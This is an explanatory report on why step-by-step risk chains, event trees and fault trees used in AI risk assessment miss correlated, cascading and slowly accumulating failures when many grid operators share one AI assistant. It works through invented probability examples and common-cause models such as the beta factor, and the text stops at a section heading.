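# Why step-by-step risk chains miss correlated and cascading AI failures in infrastructure

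## How AI risk assessment uses step-by-step chains

AI risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Its methods come mostly from older industries, especially nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers had to assess accidents too rare to estimate from past records. The usual procedure is to trace a path from an initial problem to a loss, split the path into steps, and assign a probability to each step. This suits cases in which one thing goes wrong and leads to the next. It is less obviously suited to critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance whose disruption would seriously harm the public. Many organisations in these sectors may run the same AI model, and the systems depend on one another, so failures can happen together or cause one another.

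Step-by-step risk chains use a fairly settled vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In AI work it is usually a model capability, such as skill at writing malware, or a model fault, such as a tendency to misread sensor data. Harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, lost money or households without power. An initiating event starts a particular sequence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario as "a logically ordered chain of events" running from a single hazard or initiating event to a concrete harm. According to the paper, a well-formed scenario also lists the conditions that must already hold, the human actions along the way, and the barriers that may stop the sequence or fail to.

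### Event trees and fault trees

Suppose a power-grid operator uses an AI assistant during storms to recommend how to reroute electricity around strained lines. In any one storm, the assistant gives wrong advice with probability 0.1. If the advice is wrong, the control-room staff accept it with probability 0.2. If they accept it, an outage follows with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

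An event tree lays this out forwards in time, starting from the initiating event, here the storm, and branching at each point where things can go well or badly. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

| What happens after the storm begins | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The advice is wrong and the staff reject it | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
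| The staff accept wrong advice and the grid holds | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.01 |
| The staff accept wrong advice and an outage follows | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.01 |

The four probabilities add up to 1 because they cover every outcome the tree includes. A sequential risk chain, also called a risk pathway or harm pathway, is one route through such a tree. The last row shows the chain of interest here, which has a probability of 0.01 per storm.

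A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts from the loss, known as the top event, and works back to whatever could have produced it, joining causes with logic gates. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur. An OR gate needs just one of them. In the grid example the outage sits above an AND gate with three inputs: wrong advice, acceptance by the staff, and a grid too strained to absorb the mistake. Now let a falling tree also be able to cut the power, with probability 0.03 per storm. An OR gate joins the two routes. If they are independent, the chance of an outage by at least one of them is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or 0.0397. (The falling tree has then served its purpose, and the example goes on without it.)

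Fault trees also show minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the loss. This example has two, a falling tree by itself and the three failures that must occur together on the AI route. An engineer can see from this, before estimating any probabilities, that the grid has no second safeguard against falling trees.

The two diagrams work best together. At each fork of an event tree, a safeguard either works or fails, and a fault tree for that safeguard supplies the probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an overview that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, traces the first large-scale use of the pair to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study quantified the risk of a catastrophe that nobody had observed by breaking it into smaller events that people could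 observe or at least estimate. AI risk analysts face much the same problem, which largely explains why the method appeals to them.

### From a capability to a harm

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, carry the nuclear tradition over to general-purpose AI. Their assessors trace pathways forwards from what a model can do and backwards from the harms to be feared. One of their forward chains begins with advanced reasoning, passes through the exploitation of a software vulnerability and the disruption of critical infrastructure, and ends in harm to society. To show how such a path becomes a number, they offer a deliberately simplified formula, which in slightly shortened form is:

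P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last factor is the chance of harm once someone has misused the capability, not the chance of harm in general. With these conditions, the product follows from the ordinary rules of probability and does not require the steps to be independent. An assessor assumes independence only when estimating each factor as if the others did not matter. The storm example has the same form, with a model fault in place of misuse.

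Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that anyone can defend exact probabilities for unprecedented events, so their assessors place each likelihood in a wide band. The highest band covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers odds longer than one in a trillion. The framework also has optional "propagation operators", which label the ways a harm can grow or spread between steps, including accumulation, compounding and correlation. When an operator applies, the assessor writes a new scenario with its own severity and likelihood, so interactions enter the assessment as additional chains. For clusters of related pathways, the framework points to Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each variable depends on others, but its basic unit remains the single path.

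Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, push further towards hard numbers. They treat risk as the product of three quantities: how often something sets the sequence going, the probability that the sequence then runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency again, into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year. Expected annual harm is then

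N × a × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × H

where N is the number of actors, a the attempts per actor, each p the chance of getting through one stage of the attack given success so far, and H the damage from a success. To take invented figures, fifty criminal groups making four attempts a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success and $5 million of damage each time, would cause expected damage of $10 million a year.

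Most of the work is in assigning values to these letters. Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. In cyber offence, the field where they tested the method most, there are 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and they use historical data and judgements of plausibility to narrow these to a representative few. They then break each scenario into steps and estimate every quantity for a world with little or no AI, using past incidents where they can. Next they look for indicators of what AI adds, which in practice are benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks used to score a model. Experts link these scores to risk by answering questions such as "If this task is the hardest that a model can reliably solve, how likely is a crime group with full access to the model to succeed at this step?" Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value,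 and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them, and the analysts combine the results.

The final step is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from the range the experts allowed. This is useful because uncertainty compounds when probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three figures in the storm example could be half or double its stated value, the chance of an outage could lie anywhere from 0.00125 to 0.08. A simulation shows how the results are spread over such a range, so analysts can estimate the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum, which they couldn't do from the single number that one multiplication gives.

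Murray and colleagues report one small test of their review process. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, in a model they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved one reviewer in one field, and it tested whether an expert notices a wrong number, not whether the scenario has the right steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method, uses a full expert study for only one scenario and experiments with language models as stand-in estimators to cover more scenarios. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk, because the chosen scenarios are only a fraction of those that could occur.

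Murray and colleagues avoid steps at which different outcomes would send the attack down different paths. They also do not claim that the method applies to diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers the fast collapse of a power grid. However, they draw their list of possible targets from official lists of critical infrastructure sectors, so the method covers an attack on a single bank or hospital.

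### What chains are good for

A step-by-step chain is useful even when its numbers are rough. Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability score is not a measure of risk, and a chain forces the analyst to spell out what else must happen before anyone is harmed. This helps show where a safeguard would do the most good. In the storm example, retraining the assistant might cut its error rate from 0.1 to 0.08, while requiring a second engineer to confirm each recommendation might cut acceptance of wrong advice from 0.2 to 0.02. Retraining would then lower the chance of an outage from 0.01 to 0.008, and the confirmation rule would lower it to 0.001. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a measure's effect depends on the proportion by which it reduces the probability of its step, not on how large that probability was at first. The chain also shows which estimates are the shakiest and matter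 most to the result, and therefore where further testing would be worthwhile.

Numerical estimates can also be compared with a limit set in advance. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No one could enforce such a rule against a risk described only as "significant". A forecast that AI will increase some category of damage tenfold can also prove wrong in public, which gives the forecasters a reason to improve it.

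### What the EU Code asks for, and two meanings of "systemic"

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of analysis. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security Chapter is for companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that signs commits to develop scenarios for each such risk, model the risk from those scenarios with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and then estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix, or a range of percentages paired with a range of euro amounts.

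The Code's modelling measure doesn't specify a method, so Jackson and colleagues are right in substance to object that the Code leaves "state of the art" undefined, although the glossary defines the phrase as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. A company could comply by using event trees, and the measure doesn't rule out a network model or a simulation.

The surrounding language nevertheless favours step-by-step chains. The glossary explains risk modelling in terms of the pathways by which a risk might materialise, and a company reporting a serious incident must set out "the chain of events" behind it along with a root cause analysis. For serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the chain of events is due within two days of the company learning that its model was involved, the Code's shortest deadline for a first incident report,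 while the root cause analysis can follow in a later report. An appendix does list compounding or cascading effects among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, but the Code leaves companies to find a method that can represent them.

The word "systemic" can confuse readers because in the Act it refers mainly to the power of the model and the scale of the harm. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with equivalent impact, such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter say, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that the core of the definition is that the risk be specific to capabilities at or beyond the frontier. The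 Act's definition does mention effects that spread at scale along the value chain, but such connections are not what makes a risk systemic in the Act's sense.

In finance and engineering, and in this report, systemic risk means the risk that a large part of an interconnected system fails together. A risk can meet this definition or the Act's without meeting the other. A lone attacker who builds a pathogen with the help of a frontier model presents a systemic risk under the Act, even though the path from model to harm may be a single chain. A small model that misleads many grid operators in one night presents a systemic risk in the network sense, but it would normally fall outside the Act's category because it lacks frontier capability.

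### Ten operators, one assistant

In a larger version of the storm example, ten grid operators in separate regions use the same AI assistant, and one large storm crosses all ten regions. For each operator, as above, the probability is 0.1 that the advice is wrong, 0.2 that the operator accepts wrong advice, and 0.5 that an outage then follows. A chain for any one operator correctly gives a 0.01 probability of an outage. Adding up the ten results also correctly gives an average of 0.1 regional outages per storm. But none of the chains shows how often two, five or all ten regions lose power in the same storm.

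## What a chain assumes, and where the assumptions break

Critics of step-by-step risk assessment think that gaps like the one in the ten-operator example come from the form of the chain, not from carelessness in filling it in. Put at full strength, their argument is that a set of chains gives the right total risk only if five assumptions hold:

1. *A starting point.* The analyst can identify the event that begins each sequence.
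2. *One-way causes.* Each step affects later steps and never acts back on earlier ones.
3. *Dependence accounted for.* The steps within a chain, and the separate chains, are independent of one another, or else the analyst has modelled how they depend on one another.
4. *Harms that add.* Several chains together do as much harm as the sum of what each would do alone.
5. *A complete list.* The analyst can write down the scenarios that matter before any of them happens.

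Few critics press all five points. "Total risk" can mean the expected loss, which is the average over many storms, or the tail risk, which is the probability of rare and very large losses. A set of chains can give the right expected loss but a badly wrong tail risk.

### Which failures break which assumptions

Correlated failures occur together more often than independence predicts. Suppose the supplier of the AI assistant sends all ten operators a faulty update on the day before a storm. The sequence has a clear starting point and no loops, and an analyst could easily have thought of it beforehand. But ten separately assessed chains miss the dependence between the operators, because they treat one fault as ten unrelated faults. The failures can be correlated even if no power line connects the regions.

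In a cascading failure, the failure of one part raises the load on other parts, or removes something that supported them, and they fail too. If one region loses its main lines, its power may flow through a neighbouring region, and the chance that a mistake there leads to an outage is then no longer 0.5. The neighbour's outage may then delay repairs in the first region, so causes run in both directions. The list of scenarios also becomes very long. Ten regions can fail in 1,023 combinations. If the order matters, as it does when each outage shifts load onto the remaining regions, there are 9,864,100 possible sequences. Most of these would never occur or would closely resemble others, but engineers need a way to find the important ones without listing them all.

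Slow accumulation is harder to fit into a chain because no single event marks it. Suppose that over two quiet years the control-room staff come to trust the assistant, and start accepting wrong advice half the time instead of one time in five. Over the same period the operator cuts its spare capacity, so accepted wrong advice now leads to an outage with probability 0.8. The chance of an outage per storm rises from 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.04. A chain would treat the next storm as the initiating event, but the risk quadrupled because of the gradual changes in trust and capacity before it.

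| Assumption | Correlated failure | Cascading failure | Slow accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A starting point | Holds | Usually holds | Fails in substance: a trigger exists but explains little |
| One-way causes | Holds | Fails if a failure acts back on its cause | Often fails |
| Dependence accounted for | Fails if analysts assess each chain alone | Fails if analysts assess each chain alone | Fails if old estimates stay in use |
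| Harms that add | Fails if simultaneous losses cost more | Usually fails | Fails if small disruptions wear down the same defences |
| A complete list | Often holds | Hard to meet | Hard to meet, since many triggers would do |

### Perrow, Leveson and Kasirzadeh

The oldest main source for this critique is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) sets out the theory's two central ideas. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly alters many others. Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent,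 which he called "normal" in the sense of inevitable. If he is right, no list of scenarios for such a system can be complete.

Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, which does add complexity and can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to Michigan's Fermi reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. US air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a controller's mistake. Some protections also work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the accident, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks. Perrow's two properties also describe cascades better than correlated failures. Ten regions with no lines between them are loosely coupled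 in his sense, but a shared assistant can still mislead operators in all of them.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticizes event chains in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), though she accepts that they work well for physical breakdowns in relatively simple systems. She objects that the choice of initiating event is arbitrary, because an analyst could always have gone further back. She also objects that the links in a chain are nearly always direct, which makes it difficult to include feedback.

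Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the critique to the 1984 release of toxic gas from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. A chain for the accident might run: a worker washes some pipes without fitting a safety disk, water leaks into a tank, an explosion occurs, a relief valve opens, gas escapes, and the wind carries it into a populated area. (Union Carbide's lawyers blamed sabotage for the water, but the later steps are the same either way.) This chain leaves out the state of the plant. To save money, the plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool. Managers had then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match the warmer tank, and staff had stopped logging temperatures. The company had also halved the number of maintenance and operating workers. Leveson argues that if the worker had fitted the disk, something else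 would have set off an accident. Nobody can test that claim, although a similar, less harmful leak had occurred the year before.

Leveson also describes accidents in which no component fails. At a chemical reactor in England, the control computer was programmed to leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault appeared. A signal that a gearbox was low on oil arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer therefore held the flow at a low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. A fault tree made up of component failures would not include this sequence. Leveson uses Perrow's term "system accident" for such cases and contrasts them with component failure accidents, which she says include cascading failures. Her main distinction therefore groups cascades with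 the accidents that event chains were meant for, so anyone who cites her against using chains for cascades needs a further argument, such as the difficulty of representing feedback.

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the newest statement of the critique, is fairly mild. It describes the assumptions behind fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment as "no longer complete" and calls for an accident model that includes the chain of failures and goes beyond it.

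In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse through slow accumulation as well as through an abrupt catastrophe. The abrupt, or "decisive", kind is typically caused by a superintelligent system. In the "accumulative" kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption have weakened institutions and markets. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and the weakened systems bring one another down.

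This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh says simulations should further test and refine the hypothesis. Its scale is far beyond that of a regional power cut, but the mechanism is the same as in the storm example, where staff were too trusting and there was too little spare capacity. The hypothesis includes a triggering event, so an analyst could still draw a chain from the cyberattack to the collapse. However, that chain would do little to help prevent the collapse if most of the danger had built up over the preceding years and another trigger would have had the same effect.

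### Three meanings of "linear"

Critics often sum up their case by saying that chains are linear models of a nonlinear world. But "linear" has at least three meanings in this literature, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

- *In sequence*: causes follow one another in a line and do not loop back. Leveson uses the word this way when objecting that chains have trouble with feedback.
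- *Additive*: two causes together do as much harm as the sum of what each does alone. This meaning is at issue in the failure-mode analysis of civilisational risk by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*
- *Proportional to the cause*: twice the disturbance does twice the damage. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, lean on this meaning when they warn that small changes in a complex system can have very different overall effects.

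In mathematics, a linear function must be both additive and proportional, and the order of events doesn't matter. A real failure can also be linear in one sense of the word but not in another. If one wrong instruction blacks out a whole country through a series of line failures, the causes run in sequence, but the damage is far out of proportion to the mistake. If a faulty update causes ten outages, and the loss from each is the same whether or not the others happen, the total loss is exactly the sum of the ten, even though no outage led to another.

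This ambiguity matters when the label decides which method an assessor uses. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including linearity. Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks. The recommendations for non-linear risks include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions instead of chains of broken parts. Chin classes four of the paper's six risks as linear (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; and environmental damage) and two as non-linear (gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict).

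It is sensible to identify the type of risk before choosing a method, but some of Chin's classifications are hard to reconcile with the descriptions that accompany them. Chin calls environmental risk linear but notes that the harm builds up continuously, with no single triggering event. That makes sense if "linear" means additive, with each tonne of carbon adding a little harm, but a continuous process is a poor fit for a chain that starts with an initiating event. Kasirzadeh uses the same build-up of greenhouse gases as a model for accumulative risk. Cyber offence is a more practical problem. Chin classes it as linear and lists damage to critical infrastructure and disrupted supply chains among its consequences. The attack itself may well proceed step by step, but the power grid failures that follow may not. An assessor who relied on the label would use a traditional chain for the part of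 the scenario where cascades are likely.

Chin also draws a pathway for each of the six risks, including the two non-linear ones. For geopolitical conflict, Chin writes under "event" that any event could be the trigger. Such a diagram can still help people think about where to intervene, which is part of Chin's purpose, but it cannot be used to estimate a probability, and Chin does not try to.

### Do chains have to assume independence?

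Risk chains can use conditional probabilities to account for dependence between steps, so their defenders have a good answer to the charge that chains assume independence. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of permanent loss given that catastrophe. Conditional probabilities can also link separate chains, as when an analyst estimates the probability of an outage in one region given that a neighboring region has already lost power.

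Whether analysts do this in practice is disputed. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, people who try to predict the risk of a complex system tend to multiply small probabilities as if they were independent and get "impossibly small numbers". At Bhopal, the gas scrubber, the flare tower, the water sprays, the refrigeration and various instruments were all out of operation at once. The book argues that a chain-based assessment would most likely have treated this as a coincidence too unlikely to consider, even though much of it resulted from the same management decisions.

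That is a guess about a hypothetical assessment, and some evidence from real ones counts against it. George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who sat on a US advisory committee on reactor safety, defends quantitative risk assessment in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He writes that such assessments pay particular attention to common-cause failures, in which one shared factor disables several components. An early quantitative study of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 per cent of the probability of losing the crew or the vehicle. A traditional method had identified 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items, but two of the 20 were not on that list. The quantitative study also showed how much common-cause and cascading failures mattered, both of which Apostolakis says traditional safety methods handle very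 poorly.

Event trees and fault trees can handle dependence when experienced people set out to model it. The nuclear industry had a long time to learn how. By Apostolakis's account, about 25 years passed between the first big reactor study in 1975 and the first official guidance on using such results in regulation. The AI methods are much newer. The amount of information needed also grows quickly. Ten separate chains give ten outage probabilities, but a full description of which regions fail together needs 1,023, one for each combination of regions, unless the analyst finds structure that simplifies the problem.

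### Branches, loops and hindsight

Leveson grants that event trees can branch to show different courses of events, and that an analyst can run several chains side by side and link them by time or by common events. Feedback poses a different problem, because an effect changes its own cause. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts. An analyst can represent this as a sequence by giving each round its own steps: a power cut at noon, an internet outage at five past, and a wider power cut at ten past. This is legitimate, but the analyst has to decide how many rounds to include and estimate new probabilities for each, given everything that has already failed. That requires a model of how the two networks affect each other, and the tree only displays the model's results.

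Every accident can be told as a chain once it has happened, but this is a weaker defence of chain models than it seems. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which was the code for a different beacon. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot entered the wrong code, including haste, a mismatch between the printed chart and the computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Any one of them is enough to complete the chain. An investigator who knows the ending can always find a path to it, but a risk assessor has to choose which paths to analyse without knowing the ending.

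### Can the harms be added?

Critics often say that systemic risk is more than the sum of its parts. Sienicki and Sienicki show that it need not be. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the losses in different domains, measured in the same units over the same period, with nothing counted twice. Let E stand for the expected value, or long-run average. Then, as long as these averages are finite,

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

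This holds no matter how strongly the losses depend on one another. But Sienicki and Sienicki add that interactions may change the losses themselves, so each expected loss has to be estimated within the interacting system, not carried over from a scenario considered in isolation.

An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Two neighbouring regions each have a 0.01 chance of an outage per storm. An outage costs a region $10 million if its neighbour still has power, and $25 million if the neighbour has also lost power and has no repair crews to lend. If each region is assessed in a separate chain that assumes its neighbour has power, the expected loss is $100,000 per region, or $200,000 in total. If the outages are independent, the correct total is $203,000, close to the chains' estimate. If the outages always coincide, each region's expected loss is 0.01 × $25 million, or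 $250,000, and the total is $500,000. The total is still the sum of the two regions' expected losses, but the separate chains underestimate each one because they leave out the added cost when both regions lose power.

Now suppose that each outage costs $10 million whether or not the other occurs. The expected total is then $200,000 in both cases, just as the chains predict. But the chance of losing $20 million in one storm is 1 in 10,000 if the outages are independent and 1 in 100 if they always coincide. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the probability of a particular catastrophe is not interchangeable with the expected loss. Their conceptual analysis doesn't estimate how often AI failures interact in these ways, but it establishes that adding expected losses is valid and that the total doesn't show how likely the largest losses are.

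### How complete can the list be?

Perrow's doubt about listing scenarios in advance is only partly justified, because a systematic search finds things that engineers would otherwise overlook. Apostolakis notes that quantitative assessments cover thousands of scenarios with multiple failures, far more than traditional methods do. He also notes that the 1975 reactor study identified a significant route, missed by traditional analysis, by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building.

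A step-by-step chain can also miss dependencies between safeguards. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second for use if the first failed. A risk assessment correctly gave a low probability that both valves would fail together. But the indicator lights showed only that the first valve had power, not that it had opened. One day it stayed shut, the operator relied on the lights and did not open the second valve, and there was an explosion. The safeguards were linked because the operator's use of the second valve depended on accurate information about the first.

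Apostolakis lists problems that the assessments of 2003 handled badly or not at all: human errors during an accident, digital software failures, safety culture, and design and manufacturing errors. All of these are relevant to an AI assistant in a control room. Apostolakis also praised analysts for not treating software as a black box and not assigning it failure rates based on dubious assumptions. The 0.1 chance of wrong advice in the storm example is a failure rate for a black box. Testing can support such a figure for ordinary storms, but perhaps not for the unusual ones in which a grid is most likely to collapse. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose own framework is built on pathways, add that AI systems can create new kinds of failure that standard event sequence diagrams do not contain.

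### The charge that survives

Risk chains can branch, they need not assume independence, and systemic losses can be added to them. The critique still applies to an analyst who assesses each chain separately, with the rest of the system in its usual state, and then adds up the results. Even if every figure is correct, the total does not determine how often losses coincide, or therefore the tail risk. If one failure makes another more likely or more damaging, the expected loss is also wrong. If the usual state is slowly deteriorating, the figures go out of date without any event to prompt a revision.

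An analyst can correct for all of this, but only by knowing which parts of the system can fail from a shared cause, how load shifts when one part fails, where feedback occurs, and how much spare capacity is left this year. This information describes the whole system, so no single path from hazard to harm contains it. Once the analyst has a model that includes it, an event tree can present some of the results well. The model still covers only the interactions that someone thought to include, which is a reason to keep protections that work whatever the cause, such as a hospital's backup generator.

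## Correlated failure: one cause, many failures

If A and B are outages in two regions during the same storm, they are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) and correlated, in the sense used here, when P(A and B) is greater than that product. Correlation alone does not establish why the outages coincide. One may have caused the other, in a cascade, or both may have a common cause, such as the same faulty recommendation. A common cause can make systems fail together even if they have no contact with each other.

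The remedies also differ. Disconnecting two regions from each other can stop a cascade, but it doesn't prevent failures caused by an AI assistant that both regions use. A list of outages rarely shows which of the two happened, since both can produce simultaneous failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in several arrangements. In one, the first agent hands its work to the second, so a joint failure could be a small cascade in which the first agent's mistake spoils the second's input. In others, the agents receive the task separately and never see each other's output. Joint failures were far more common than chance would predict in these arrangements too. Propagation cannot explain that, so the cause must be something the agents shared, such as a flaw in the model or a feature of the task.

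Systems that run the same software share its defects, but they fail together only if they all meet conditions that trigger the same defect. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear plants, points out that software fails when operating conditions activate a hidden defect. Ten copies of a grid assistant, each serving a different region, might all tend to misjudge ice on power lines. If a storm brought ice to only four of the regions, the other six would still get good advice.

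### Three or more outages in one storm

In the storm example, each of ten operators has a 0.01 chance of an outage. If the operators fail independently, the number of outages follows the binomial distribution:

P(exactly k outages) = C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of ten. The formula gives a probability of 0.9044 for no outages, 0.0914 for one and 0.0042 for two. That leaves a probability of about 0.00011, or about one storm in 8,800, for three or more.

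Now suppose the ten operators receive the same advice, so that in one storm out of ten it is wrong for all of them at once. When the advice is wrong, each region has an outage with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, independently of the others. The binomial formula with 0.1 in place of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.0702 for three or more outages. Since the advice is wrong in only a tenth of storms, the overall probability is about 0.0070, or one storm in 142. This is about 60 times the probability for independent operators.

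The expected number of outages per storm is the same in both cases. It is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 with independent operators and 0.1 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.1 with shared advice. The sum of the ten chains is therefore enough to budget for an average year of repairs, but not to decide how many repair crews to keep for the worst night, because the sum is the same whether that night comes once in 142 storms or once in 8,800. If three simultaneous outages overload the rest of the grid, the true gap is even wider.

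Sharing an assistant even makes the system look safer most of the time. The probability that a storm causes at least one outage falls from 0.096 to 0.065, because outages that would have occurred in separate storms now occur together in fewer storms. Over fifty storms, about five would be expected to cause outages with independent operators, compared with about three with shared advice. Even with shared advice, there is a 70 per cent chance that none of the fifty storms would cause three or more outages. A grid could therefore run on a shared assistant for years and have a better record than before.

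An analyst who looks for strong correlations may also miss the problem. With shared advice, an outage in one region raises the chance of an outage in any other from 0.01 to 0.1, and ten regions form 45 pairs in which this can happen. Yet the correlation coefficient between any two regions' outages is only about 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the outages always coincide. Researchers in many fields would dismiss that as negligible.

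### The beta-factor model

Backup pumps in a nuclear plant are of little use if whatever disables one of them disables them all. One of the oldest ways to put a number on this danger is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts:

Q = βQ + (1 − β)Q

The first part, βQ, is the probability of a shared event that disables every component in the group. The second is the probability that the component fails by itself. So β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this is still the default common-cause model in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems.

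If β is 0.1 for the ten grid operators, a shared event with probability 0.001 blacks out all ten regions, and each region also fails independently with probability 0.009. The chance of three or more outages is then about 0.0011, ten times what it would be if all outages were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. Once β exceeds a few per cent, this chance is roughly βQ, and adding an eleventh or twelfth operator hardly changes it.

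The model's main simplification is to assume that a shared event causes an outage at every operator. In the shared-advice calculation, wrong advice reaches every operator, but each has a 90% chance of avoiding an outage. The table compares the two, with β set to 0.092 so that both give the same probability of an outage at any given operator, and of outages at both operators in any given pair.

| Outages in one storm | Independent operators | Shared advice | Beta factor, β = 0.092 |
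|---|---|---|---|
| Average number | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At least one | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| At least three | 0.00011 | 0.0070 | 0.0010 |
| At least five | 0.00000002 | 0.00016 | 0.00092 |
| All ten | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00092 |

The shared-advice model makes three or more outages seven times as likely as the beta-factor model does, but it makes the loss of all ten regions practically impossible. An analyst could not determine which model is right from data on pairs of operators, no matter how much data there was. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* makes the general point that models with the same pairwise beta factor give the same results for every pair of components and differ only in how the chance of simultaneous failure changes as the group gets larger. The same limit applies when researchers report how often two AI models make the same mistake.

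Nuclear analysts now mostly use richer models. In the alpha-factor model, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe, each size of joint failure has its own number:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here m is the number of components in the group and nₖ is the number of recorded failure events that disabled exactly k of them. For one class of motor-driven pumps, α₂ in a group of two is about 0.011, so roughly one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. For failures with an environmental cause, such as flooding, debris or extreme heat, α₂ is about 0.035.

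Estimating these numbers requires a long record of failures, and even the nuclear industry has few recent ones to count. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in US plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures, in which every component in the group was lost, fell from 25 to 2. Plants seem to have become safer, which makes the estimates harder to produce. An AI assistant introduced into control rooms last year has no such record. Using numbers from other kinds of components is risky too. Before taking account of a component's own failure record, Ma and colleagues put the alpha factors for strainers at two to three times the generic values and those for pumps well below them. Since the values vary this much between types of plant equipment, they are unlikely to be a good guide to language models.

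### Estimating β without a failure record

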